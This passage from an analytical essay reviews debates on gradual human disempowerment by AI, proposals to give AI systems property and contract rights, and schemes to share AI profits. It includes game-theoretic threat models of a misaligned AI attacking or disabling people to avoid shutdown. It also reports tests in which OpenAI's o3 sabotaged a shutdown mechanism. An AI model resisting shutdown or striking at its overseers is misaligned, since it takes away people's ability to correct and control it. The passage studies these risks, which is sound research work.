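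Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might get them more of what they want than they could get for themselves. He thinks much of the work on the problem can wait because the process is gradual. Once it has begun, people will understand it better and have powerful AI to help, whereas a takeover or a coup may leave no time to do the work later.

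Another critic made a similar case soon after the paper appeared. He expected three conditions to hold: developers could prevent AI from lying egregiously, societies would not give AI strong property rights before they had good reason to trust it, and there would be no world war. Owners could then still see what their AI was doing and change it, and politicians could still win votes by promising to end an obvious disaster. If one condition failed, catastrophe could happen in many other ways, so he preferred to work on the conditions directly. He also asked for a concrete story, with plausible steps, in which no shareholder, taxpayer or corrupt politician ends up with the wealth.

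One of the paper's co-authors agreed with much of this, but expected the condition about AI rights to fail first, because competition would push companies to let AI make decisions even if it had no legal rights. He added that many shareholders and chief executives already have little idea what their companies are doing. That is true, but shareholders still receive the dividends. The critic's request was fair, and the paper's general discussion of incentives does not satisfy it.

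Davidson then wrote such a story himself. In it, about 20 developers in several rival blocs sell AI that doesn't seek power but is somewhat misaligned. Customers gain an advantage over one another by using it, although more than 99% of what it produces goes to things that no human values. People adopt ideologies that justify this, and developers stop selling AI that would tell them the truth. The leaders are too numerous and divided to agree on a response, and they aren't in danger of dying, so they carry on. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but it became weaker when he tried to remove the assumption that the AI is misaligned.

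### Property, institutions and culture

In the discussion under Davidson's notes, Kulveit replied that ownership gives less protection than it seems. It is hard to hold a stake in the whole economy while technology is transforming it. The English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution very rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property also depends on a state that enforces it. Someone may formally own an income but have little say over how it is collected or used. For example, the British monarch has little say over the taxes that His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects in his name.

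His co-author David Duvenaud pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. Another participant replied that the law excluded AI systems from these investments too. The restriction therefore helps people who are allowed to invest over people who aren't, which leads to the concentration of wealth that Davidson already expects. (A company can also remove the restriction by listing its shares.)

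Duvenaud's point about wages is better. Wages let a worker rebuild her savings if she loses them, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. If nearly everyone lived on investments or state payments, a single theft, crash or hostile law could ruin people who had no way to recover. Most people would be much less secure, though this doesn't show that the richest owners would lose their position.

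Kulveit's strongest reply is that AI systems inside an institution will serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. A chief executive or president often serves the organisation more than they control it. If the US government's AI served the state in general, human officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship, and both citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson asked why officials who saw that they were losing power wouldn't change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state would neglect the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

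Kulveit used the British monarchy to show that formal power can outlast real power. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, James II lost his throne, and the French beheaded Louis XVI, which gave other kings a good reason to compromise. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders than gradual disempowerment. The example still supports Kulveit's point about formal power, but it is weak evidence that rulers lose real power without noticing.

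Kulveit objected that Davidson treats people's preferences as fixed, although culture largely creates them, so whoever produces most of the culture can change what buyers want. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with hardly any money, that influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that Musk remains exceptionally productive, that culture would select against ideas that severely harmed people, and that human owners would control the AI that made the culture. Duvenaud replied that people already produce clickbait for money, and that an owner might hold shares in a company that made harmful content because it sold well, whatever the owner thought of the content.

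The share of AI-made content that each side pays for may matter less than either side assumes. One commenter imagined that groups favouring human control paid for only 1% of this content and their opponents paid for 99%. If 1% was enough to make content about as engaging as content can be, people could choose whichever side's content appealed to them more. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on a limit to how persuasive AI can become, and nobody knows whether one exists.

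### Whether leaders would cooperate to stop it

David Krueger, another co-author of the paper, argued that leaders might lose power even without misaligned AI or bad advice. A leader could knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting the AI do as it likes with the leader's domain afterward. Each leader who accepts gains an advantage now, which puts pressure on the others to accept too, even if they care about the distant future. Cooperation would leave them all better off, but they would have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and there may be no obviously fair division.

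Davidson thinks cooperation would be fairly easy, because only a few people would have to agree, they would deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. Duvenaud answered that leaders who can already get excellent advice regularly appoint and listen to bad advisers. Both points are plausible. A small group can reach an agreement more easily than a large one, but this group includes the leaders of the United States and China.

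Krueger's deeper worry is that safer AI may perform worse. Developers might then know how to align AI and still not do it, because their competitors wouldn't. The damage depends on whether the setback happens once or keeps recurring. Suppose two groups start out equal, and only one insists on keeping people in charge. If doing so sets it back a month at the start, it stays a month behind, which it may well survive. If doing so reduces its relative strength by 1% every month, after ten years it has about 30% of its rival's strength, and the gap is still widening. The optimists generally expect something like the one-time setback and the pessimists something like the recurring one, but neither side has measured it.

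Krueger also complained that Davidson's standard for taking a danger seriously was too high, since a danger can be less likely than a coup and still deserve attention. For illustration, if misalignment or extreme power concentration had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, a danger ten times less likely would have a 2% chance, which is a lot for a permanent loss of human influence. Davidson accepted the criticism and qualified his summary. He also agreed that culture could start to favour handing power to AI even if people stayed rich, though he preferred to describe this as competitive pressure to rely on misaligned AI.

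### A company whose AI obeys it perfectly

Some of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". Suppose the directors of a shipping company tell its AI to increase long-term profit within the law. The AI does this without ever lying or seeking power for itself. It replaces 5,000 employees, outbids a housing developer for land beside a port, and pays for a legal campaign to lower port taxes. The directors receive accurate reports, but they approve every decision because they can't follow the reasoning behind most of them. Annual profit rises from $100 million to $1 billion.

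| Meaning of "aligned" | Is the company's AI aligned? | Does this kind of disempowerment require misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| It does what the company wants | Yes | No |
| It also looks after the directors and warns them if they are losing control | Only if it gives the warning | Probably, if the directors are to lose power too |
| It does what humanity would want after careful thought | No | Yes, by definition |

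Kulveit said he was using roughly the first meaning, which he considers the common one. He added the condition that the AI settles conflicts between its developer's wishes in a way that is not egregiously bad. He conceded that the story would need misalignment if "aligned" meant something like the third. Davidson often relies on the second, because the leaders he describes have AI that tells them the truth about where they are heading. An AI can satisfy the first meaning without the second. For example, the shipping company might never have asked its AI for such a warning, and the directors' personal interests may differ from the company's.

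Davidson replied that even if he used Kulveit's definition, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. The remaining disagreement is about what the directors can do once they understand their situation.

Suppose the directors order the AI to rehire the staff and sell the port land for housing. The AI obeys perfectly, but the company's costs are now higher than its competitors', and within two years it is bankrupt and a rival owns its ships. Full control of their AI gave the directors almost no control over the shipping industry. The company could survive if all the shipping companies made the same change together, or if a government required it. The example therefore supports both Kulveit and colleagues' claim that obedient AI is not enough and Davidson's claim that the outcome then depends on whether people can cooperate.

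The example also leaves the shareholders rich. They receive a billion dollars a year, while the dismissed employees and the families without homes have lost influence. This is concentration of economic power, as Davidson would expect. The shareholders could also lose influence if competition forced the company to reinvest the whole billion every year in ships and computing power, leaving them with a fortune on paper that they could never spend. They could sell their shares and live well, but then they would have no more say in the industry. This is close to Krueger's bargain. It doesn't require the AI to disobey anyone, but it does require competition to stay fierce for a very long time, with no monopoly, cartel or government to relieve it.

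### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating AI risks include only feedback that makes the problem worse, so society slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects that people would organise, strike, vote and fight, and that some of this would slow or reverse the process.

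People also react to what they expect. A healthy bank can fail if its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to make people powerless could cause upheaval long before AI is able to take their power away. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", meaning a break in how society works caused by the approach of advanced AI, even if that AI never arrives.

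The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They give two reasons for doubt. Companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, and AI surveillance could make protest ineffective. But they don't estimate how strong resistance would be compared with the pressures against it, and their conclusion depends on that comparison. Resistance isn't entirely reassuring either, because Jedlička expects that it could involve major social conflict, which would make it hard for a country to make careful decisions about AI.

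People's ability to resist also affects whether much of the work can wait, as Davidson suggests. A slow process gives people time to respond, but it may also weaken their ability to do so. Workers, for example, can strike only while employers need them. Waiting is reasonable if people will recognise the danger while they can still use strikes, elections and property rights against it. Somebody would have to watch for the signs, so even those who agree with Davidson have reason to want the measurements that Kulveit and colleagues propose.

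### What counts as losing control

Whether the gradual form is a loss of control depends on what people had control of. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that most writing on the subject never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To be in control in this sense, people must be able to choose and change their goals. They also need a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. Finally, the parts of the system they use must work toward roughly the same ends.

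By this definition, people can lose control without AI gaining any. A family that can no longer find a home near the port has lost control over an important part of its life, even though the shipping company's AI does exactly what it is told. The company's directors still control the AI, but they can no longer choose a goal that their competitors would punish. Chin and colleagues therefore consider their own definition of loss of control close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

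The drawback of this definition is its breadth. A town that loses its only factory to a cheaper competitor has also lost control over some of its goals, and Chin and colleagues acknowledge that losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time. They deal with this by treating control as a matter of degree that depends on who has it and at what level. This helps both sides of the debate replace claims that are too vague to test, such as "humanity is losing control," with ones that are fairly easy to check, such as "shareholders can no longer stop their company from doing something they all oppose."

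People can also lose control in a single conversation with a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in how people use chatbots. It counts a user as disempowered if they end up with a distorted picture of reality or make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, not merely if they follow a chatbot's advice. The paper describes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as a more permanent and structural form of disempowerment, and predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. Individual chats are therefore at best indirect evidence about what will happen to economies and states.

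Other researchers define loss of control much more narrowly. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They judged whether each study really measured the property, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some evidence for it but the evidence has serious limitations. They state explicitly that this doesn't mean the risk is small. The models they assessed date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the conclusion is already old for this field.

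Uuk and colleagues count control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and they concentrate on systems that seek power. They leave out passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions. This was a sensible way to keep the review manageable, but it means that neither side can cite "weakly plausible" as a verdict on gradual disempowerment.

The shipping company's AI would pass every test for deception, self-preservation and unauthorised copying, so evidence about a gradual loss of influence has to come from companies and governments as well as from tests of models. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. It would also help to know how often the people in charge overrule the AI, and what happens to their company when they do.

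## The proposal to give AI systems property and contract rights

Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting such ownership. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, instead want the law to let advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue anyone who damages them, as companies already can. Their aim is human safety, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. They think a misaligned AI would be less likely to attack people if it had more to gain from trading with them.

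### Why each side might strike first

The argument concerns misaligned AI of moderate power, which can plan around what others will do and has some chance of defeating humanity but no certainty. Under present law, such a system is its owner's property. If its goals overlap by 40% with those of the company that owns it, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has a strong reason to switch it off or retrain it. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to disable the people who could do it, and they can foresee that too. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

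Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks (tries to permanently disempower the other) or holds back. The table combines two of their tables and shows one side's payoffs, which are the same for the other side.

| Choice | Other side attacks | Other side holds back, no trade | Other side trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Hold back, or trade if possible | 0 | 3,000 | More than 5,000 |

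Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trade raises the payoff for mutual peace from 3,000 to more than 5,000, so attacking a peaceful partner is no longer the better choice.

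Salib and Goldstein show that a simpler concession, a right not to be deleted, would work only with certain payoffs. People could still make the AI work for them, as long as they treated it better. The AI would obey only if it got more than the 1,000 it could expect from fighting, and people would prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they kept more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold when there is 5,000 to divide, but not when there is 3,999. Because people would be giving something up, the AI would also have reason to expect them to break the promise later.

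### How small contracts could keep the peace

Courts can enforce small bargains between humans and AIs, but not a peace treaty, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. In a small bargain, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power that it can use as it likes. Without a contract, whichever side receives the other's contribution first does best by giving nothing back. In the paper's example, cheating is worth 5 to that side, while an honest exchange is worth 3. Both sides expect to be cheated, so they don't trade. If a court makes the cheater pay damages, cheating is worth only 2, so both keep their word.

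An honest exchange is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 of them are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns. The right to sue over damage is meant to stop people from extracting good terms from the AI by threatening to destroy it.

Even then, peace isn't guaranteed. If the AI expects people to attack, it still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0. The more valuable trade is, the less trust the AI needs to keep trading. If trade is worth 6,000, the AI should attack whenever it thinks people are more likely than not to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, it should keep trading unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above five in six. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, while people could still make the AI work for nothing. Giving up that advantage would be a believable sign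 of peaceful intentions because people would lose something by doing it.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These cases support the general idea, but neither group in them could copy its workers or expected to do without the other's labour. Trade also failed to prevent the First World War, which they list among the wars that fear of a rising power may have caused.

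### How much the AI must value the future

The figure of 1,667 exchanges applies only if the AI values the last one as much as the first. Salib and Goldstein write that if the AI discounted the future, more exchanges would be needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 99.9% as much to the AI as the one before, even an endless series adds up to 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 an attack is worth. For trade to be worth more than an attack, each exchange has to be worth more than 99.94% as much as the one before. With one exchange a day, the AI could value next year about 20% less than this year and still prefer trade. With one a month, it could value next year only 0.7% less. A small risk that trade will end has the same effect as discounting, so an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon has little reason to wait for the gains from trade.

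The model also treats past earnings oddly, because an attacker gets a total of 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned before. The paper's appendix gives a shorter example with three exchanges worth 4 each and an attack worth 10, so trading all three times earns 12, compared with 10 for attacking. But an AI that traded twice, kept its 8 and then attacked would have 18. If attackers can keep their earnings, only the value of future trade deters them. The gain from attacking should also grow over time, because years of trade would create more wealth to seize.

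None of this refutes the proposal, because trade could still be worth more than war if it were frequent, large and had no foreseeable end. But these conditions are much harder to meet than a requirement of 1,667 small bargains, and for trade to have no foreseeable end, people must have something to sell for a very long time.

### What people would still have to sell

At first, people could sell the AI their computers and raw materials, but after that they would have only their work to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AI to eventually become better than people at every useful task. They argue that people could still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, meaning that they would give up less than the AI would by spending time on them.

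Their example is Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant. Alice could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice would lose $500 in legal fees by doing it herself, so she gains $200 by hiring Betty, even though Betty is slower. In the same way, an AI obsessed with finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing power to find primes.

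The difficulty is that what Alice gives up also limits what she will pay. Changing the numbers shows how low the limit can go.

| Alice's situation | Cost of doing the return herself | Most that Betty can earn for her hour |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour, worth $1,000 an hour | $500 | $500 |
| One minute, worth $1,000 an hour | $16.67 | $16.67 |
| Half an hour, as a program that costs $2 an hour to copy and run | $1 | $1 |

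If Betty has no better offer, both still gain from a deal in the last row, perhaps at 80 cents. Comparative advantage guarantees that some such deal exists (leaving aside the cost of arranging it), but not that it pays Betty enough to buy lunch. The same limit explains why wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model once machines can do the last task.

The program in the last row is cheap because Alice can always run another copy. If chips were so scarce that an hour of computing cost $1,000, Betty could again earn up to $500. Human wages in such an economy would therefore depend heavily on the price of computing, and cheaper chips would make people poorer unless their living costs also fell.

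People also need food, land and energy, which an AI might want for itself. If feeding Betty uses energy worth $5 to the AI and her work saves it $1, the AI would be $4 better off without her. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have an incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. They are more hopeful about an AI short of chips, which people don't need to survive, and they suggest that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors, ending the competition for energy. That could happen, but it would depend on how technology develops, and no contract could bring it about.

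So people could have a comparative advantage and still be in danger. Trade can prevent a war only if the AI's gains from it exceed everything the AI could take from people, and saving 20 cents on a tax return is far less than that.

### When no court can punish the AI

Courts can enforce contracts against parties far richer and cleverer than the judge, as long as those parties have assets the court can seize. A multinational pays damages because a court could otherwise take the money from its bank accounts. Courts could have similar power over an AI that kept its money and computers within their jurisdiction, but not over one that could hide its assets or overpower the police. Salib and Goldstein admit that granting rights would not help against a system so strong that it had nothing to fear or gain from people.

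A clever AI could also keep every contract and still exploit people who didn't understand what they had signed. Salib and Goldstein mention that most American states let children cancel their contracts, and use this to explain why today's gullible AI systems shouldn't have rights yet. If AI becomes much more capable, adults might need the same protection when they make contracts with it.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks what would happen if nobody could punish the AI. He assumes a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. It trades for the zinc if the punishment for theft is severe enough to make stealing the worse option. If there is no punishment but there are several such AIs, people can move to the territory of whichever steals least. If there is only one and nobody can escape, it may still limit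 what it takes, as a dictator might tax a country instead of looting it.

Suppose an AI that takes everything gets 100 this year but only 10 a year afterwards, because people stop producing a surplus. If it taxes people instead, it gets 40 every year. The AI prefers the tax if it values each year's income at least two thirds as much as the previous year's. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to choose the tax. He concludes that the worst outcome will happen only if punishment, escape and patience all fail.

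That conclusion depends on the AI needing people to produce the zinc. If robots could run the seized mines and bring in 60 a year, taking everything would be better than the tax in every year, and the advantage would be even larger for a more patient AI. Thompson answers that people may keep a comparative advantage in mining, but relying on that gives his argument the same weakness as Salib and Goldstein's.

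Thompson's last case is an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could produce barely enough for themselves, leaving nothing worth stealing, until the AI paid them in advance. He bases this on a study of trade with bandits in precolonial Africa. This strategy works if the AI can steal goods but can't force people to work. Thompson accepts that a superintelligence might enslave people, and says it would then feed, educate and treat them well enough to keep them productive. He doesn't count this as the worst outcome, but permanent enslavement would be an existential catastrophe by most definitions.

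Thompson's analysis also casts doubt on a proposal to make AI safer by having it care only about the near future. Some researchers favor this because such an AI would have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that if the AI were already powerful, it would also have less reason to leave people anything. Both effects are plausible. An AI that cares little about the future is less likely to spend years preparing a takeover, but it also places less value on future trade with people.

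### Telling one AI from another

Contracts need identifiable parties. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player and leave open how to tell them apart. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with an imagined case. An AI assistant offers to speed up its user's home internet, and the user accepts. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from several other developers. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these systems connected the user's home to a defence contractor's network. Some of the models no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to make the connection.

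Courts would need to identify the person responsible for an AI's actions, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. To deter the AI itself, courts would also need to identify a lasting agent with fairly stable goals that a penalty could frustrate, which they call "thick" identity. A fine on one copy would do little to deter the AI if another copy with the same goals kept the money.

They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It would hold property and make contracts in its own name. It could act only with a digital certificate, which a public register would link to its owners. The AI in charge could give other systems limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require any AI that acts in public to work through such a company. (Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise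 organisations that software governs.)

The certificate would show which company had acted, but not its AI's goals. For those, Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives. An AI that controls a company's money and computing power has reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Companies that choose badly lose their resources and disappear. Over time, Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving company to behave like a single agent that aims to avoid fines.

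This is plausible for systems with stable goals, but current models may not have a stable idea of what counts as themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". If such a change in wording affects how much a model resists shutdown, it is hard to predict whether the model would care about a company's bank balance.

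### Peaceful trade and the loss of influence

The most obvious objection to AI property rights is that AI systems could become rich enough to take over. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI able to win a war might still prefer peace. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the world's resources and each side had an even chance of winning. By fighting, each side could expect to get 40% of the original resources on average, so both would be better off with a peaceful division that gave each more than 40%.

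The same calculation shows how much people might have to give up for peace. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from a war, and people could expect 8%. Both sides would still prefer a peaceful division, but people could keep at most 28%. The AI could get the rest without attacking anyone, because people would be better off giving it up in bargains than fighting.

Salib and Goldstein also argue that rights can't make war more likely, because without them a moderately powerful AI would almost certainly attack. At worst, rights delay the war until the AI is stronger. But this conclusion follows from the payoffs they chose. As Thorstad points out, an agent that would benefit from power won't necessarily pursue it no matter what it has to give up. If a particular AI would have left people alone anyway, giving it wealth only adds a danger.

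The proposal would attach duties to the rights to limit the danger. AI systems could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight. They would have to record how they used computing power and share copies of their weights with regulators. They would have no right to copy themselves freely and no general right to privacy. Penalties would depend on how much power an AI gained by breaking a rule, even if nobody had yet been harmed. These limits are sensible, but they need regulators who stay independent of the AI systems that pay for much of the economy.

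Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite to withdraw the rights if the experiment went badly. They imagine a frightening event prompting this, such as a failed takeover, but gradual disempowerment might never involve one. If AI systems honoured every contract while people's share of wealth fell from 90% to 10%, the outcome would count as a success in the game because nobody attacked.

Human ownership of A-corps would make the profits legally belong to people, but it may not solve the problem. The proposal gives AIs property so that they will value future trade, and an AI has little reason to do so if the owner can empty the company's account at any time. If the owner can't touch the money, the AI controls it in practice, and the owner resembles the nominal rulers whom Kulveit described. An intermediate rule could give the owners a fixed share of the profits and let the AI spend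 the rest on its own goals.

Taxes on AI income raise the same problem. Salib and Goldstein note that an extortionate tax would destroy the benefits of giving AI property and contract rights. A government would have to leave a powerful AI enough income to make peace worthwhile for it, and would have to leave it more as it became stronger.

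## The proposal to give the public a share in AI profits

As long as people own the AI systems and governments can tax the owners, an obvious response to lost wages is to pay everyone a share of the profits. The proposal also helps show how job loss relates to loss of control. If sharing the income would remove the whole danger, job loss is a problem for economic policy, however large it becomes. But if people could receive a generous income and still be in danger, payments would leave a further problem unsolved, one closer to a loss of control.

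### Promises, funds, taxes and payments

An early proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2019) by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggests that AI companies commit in advance to donate a large part of any profits so big that only an economically transformative breakthrough could produce them. For example, a company might promise 20% of any yearly profit above $1 trillion. If it later earned $1.5 trillion in a year, it would owe $100 billion. No company has ever earned $1 trillion in a year, so the promise costs almost nothing today and shareholders may accept it. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way, partly because taxes may not be enough if a few AI companies earn monopoly profits. But the promise binds only the companies that sign it, and somebody would have to enforce it against what might by then be the richest company in the world.

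A public wealth fund owns assets on behalf of a whole population, as Norway's does with its oil money. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a national fund that AI companies would help finance, according to The Next Web (2026). *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Boston 25 News) reports that the fund would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and could pay the returns directly to people. OpenAI also recommended corporate taxes on AI earnings and higher capital gains taxes for top earners, according to The Decoder.

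Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more demanding version in June 2026. Law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz devised the tax behind it and describe it in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. The largest AI companies would pay in newly issued shares instead of cash, until the public owned half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund, so each existing share would carry half its former claim on the profits. The fund would have seats on the companies' boards and would have to make payments to the public. In a June survey reported by Schena (2026), about seven in ten Americans favoured making AI companies give half their stock to a government fund.

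Bearer-Friend and Polcz estimate that the stake would be worth $7 trillion, or about $20,000 per American. At a 4% annual return, each person would receive about $800 a year, which would help but could not replace a wage. The stake would be worth far more if AI companies took over most paid work, which is when people would need it. It could also be worth much less. Prospect warns that the state might end up with a share of extremely expensive businesses that spend far more than they take in.

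OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that he agreed in principle with some public ownership, but not with a 50% stake. Altman has proposed giving 5% of OpenAI to a US fund. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect voluntary deals of this kind to produce shares without votes, or contracts that a later government could cancel. They are defending their own design, but their description of what a company would prefer to give away is fair.

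Governments could also tax the use of AI without owning any of it. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the tokens that customers buy from AI models. At $1 per million tokens, a firm whose customer service uses two billion tokens a month would pay $2,000 a month. The surcharge is easy to collect from a company that sells access to its models, but harder from one that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because nothing is sold. The rate would also need constant adjustment, because a fixed surcharge would soon exceed the price of the AI itself if that price kept falling as fast as it has.

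Any of these could pay for a basic income. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has suggested funding one from taxes on AI companies or on capital gains. Anthropic's own framework, summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, reserves basic income for the worst case. If US unemployment is about 5%, the framework proposes giving more people government-backed investment accounts and letting those accounts hold stakes in AI companies. At 10%, it proposes expanding unemployment insurance. It proposes basic income, wealth funds and shared equity only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. The framework sensibly advises governments to track labour-force participation and labour's share of income as well as unemployment.

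### What companies have pledged

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026) committed 5% of the company's shares to a fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If each rise is measured from the previous one, tenfold growth would allow five additions, bringing the fund to at most 15% of the shares. Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to charities or pay specific groups of people directly, and gives harm to workers from AI as an example of its concerns.

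But Anthropic owns the fund and chose a legal form that leaves the company in charge. Boston 25 News reports that a US foundation must pay out at least 5% of its endowment each year, while a limited-liability company like this one does not have to and can disclose less. Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public instead, and promised one share of SpaceX to "every kid in America". The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) values that pledge at about $10.7 billion, which comes to $146 per child. Under either plan, no one outside the company could require it to pay again.

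### South Korea's dividend

The debate about sharing is more practical in South Korea, which already has a windfall from Samsung and SK hynix, the makers of memory chips for AI data centres. Financial firms estimated that the two companies could pay more than 100 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027. All companies together paid 84.6 trillion in 2025. In May 2026, the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, wrote that part of the gains should be "structurally returned" to citizens because the whole country had spent half a century laying the industry's foundations. The Dong-Ilbo's *Presidential office floats nationwide AI dividend* (2026) reports that he cited Norway's fund as a model and named pensions, farming communities and young entrepreneurs as possible recipients.

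The main share index fell 5.1% as chip shares dropped, and opponents accused the government of promoting socialism. Kim answered that he wanted to use the extra revenue from existing taxes, not impose a new tax. Even if the government had paid out all 100 trillion won, each of the country's roughly 52 million people would have received about 1.9 million won, less than a month's full-time pay at the minimum wage.

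*South Korea plans future fund from chip tax windfall* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July the government was planning a "future response fund" instead. The fund would pay for AI development, infrastructure, housing, startups and job creation, according to *South Korea Eyes Public Fund From AI-Driven Semiconductor Profits Amid Economic Surge* (Pandey). This spending may do more good than sending each citizen a small cheque, but it gives citizens no individual claim to the money. *What defines 'excess' profits and who should benefit from them* (Jung, 2026) found no clear rules for deciding which profits were "excess".

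The companies' own employees were in a much better position to get a share of the profits. SK hynix had agreed in 2025 to put 10% of its annual operating profit into a bonus pool. The Straits Times' *South Korea floats ‘citizen dividend’ using AI profits* reports that Samsung's union wanted 15% for workers in the chip division and threatened an 18-day strike. The union could bargain because its members could disrupt production, while other citizens could only hope the government would share its revenue.

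### Why inequality could keep growing

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, published by Trammell and Patel in December 2025, argues for going beyond modest dividends. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital (machines, buildings and everything else productive besides labour) used to need workers. For example, a third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. So when owners accumulated more capital, each extra unit earned less and workers became more valuable.

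Machines that could do every job would break this mechanism, because extra robots would remain useful without extra workers. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, and capital is far more concentrated than income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares and the poorest half own 1%. The poorer half's wealth is largely in houses, and ordinary houses would be of no use in automated production.

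The gap could then widen indefinitely. If one family's wealth grows 10% a year and another's grows 7%, the ratio of the first fortune to the second quadruples in fifty years. Talented newcomers could no longer overtake old fortunes, as Drago and Laine also warned.

The argument assumes that machines can produce a good substitute for everything people produce, that capital becomes abundant, and that people still own that capital under laws that protect property. Critics of the last assumption expect AI systems to end up with the capital, and then inequality among people would not be the main problem. Trammell and Patel do not predict when full automation will arrive.

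Trammell and Patel propose a high tax on capital, with rates that rise with wealth, preferably in all countries at once. Investors can avoid a national tax by investing elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a return of 5% a year, the investor would have twice as much in the low-tax country after most of a decade. At 100% a year, which Trammell and Patel consider possible after full automation, this would take less than a year.

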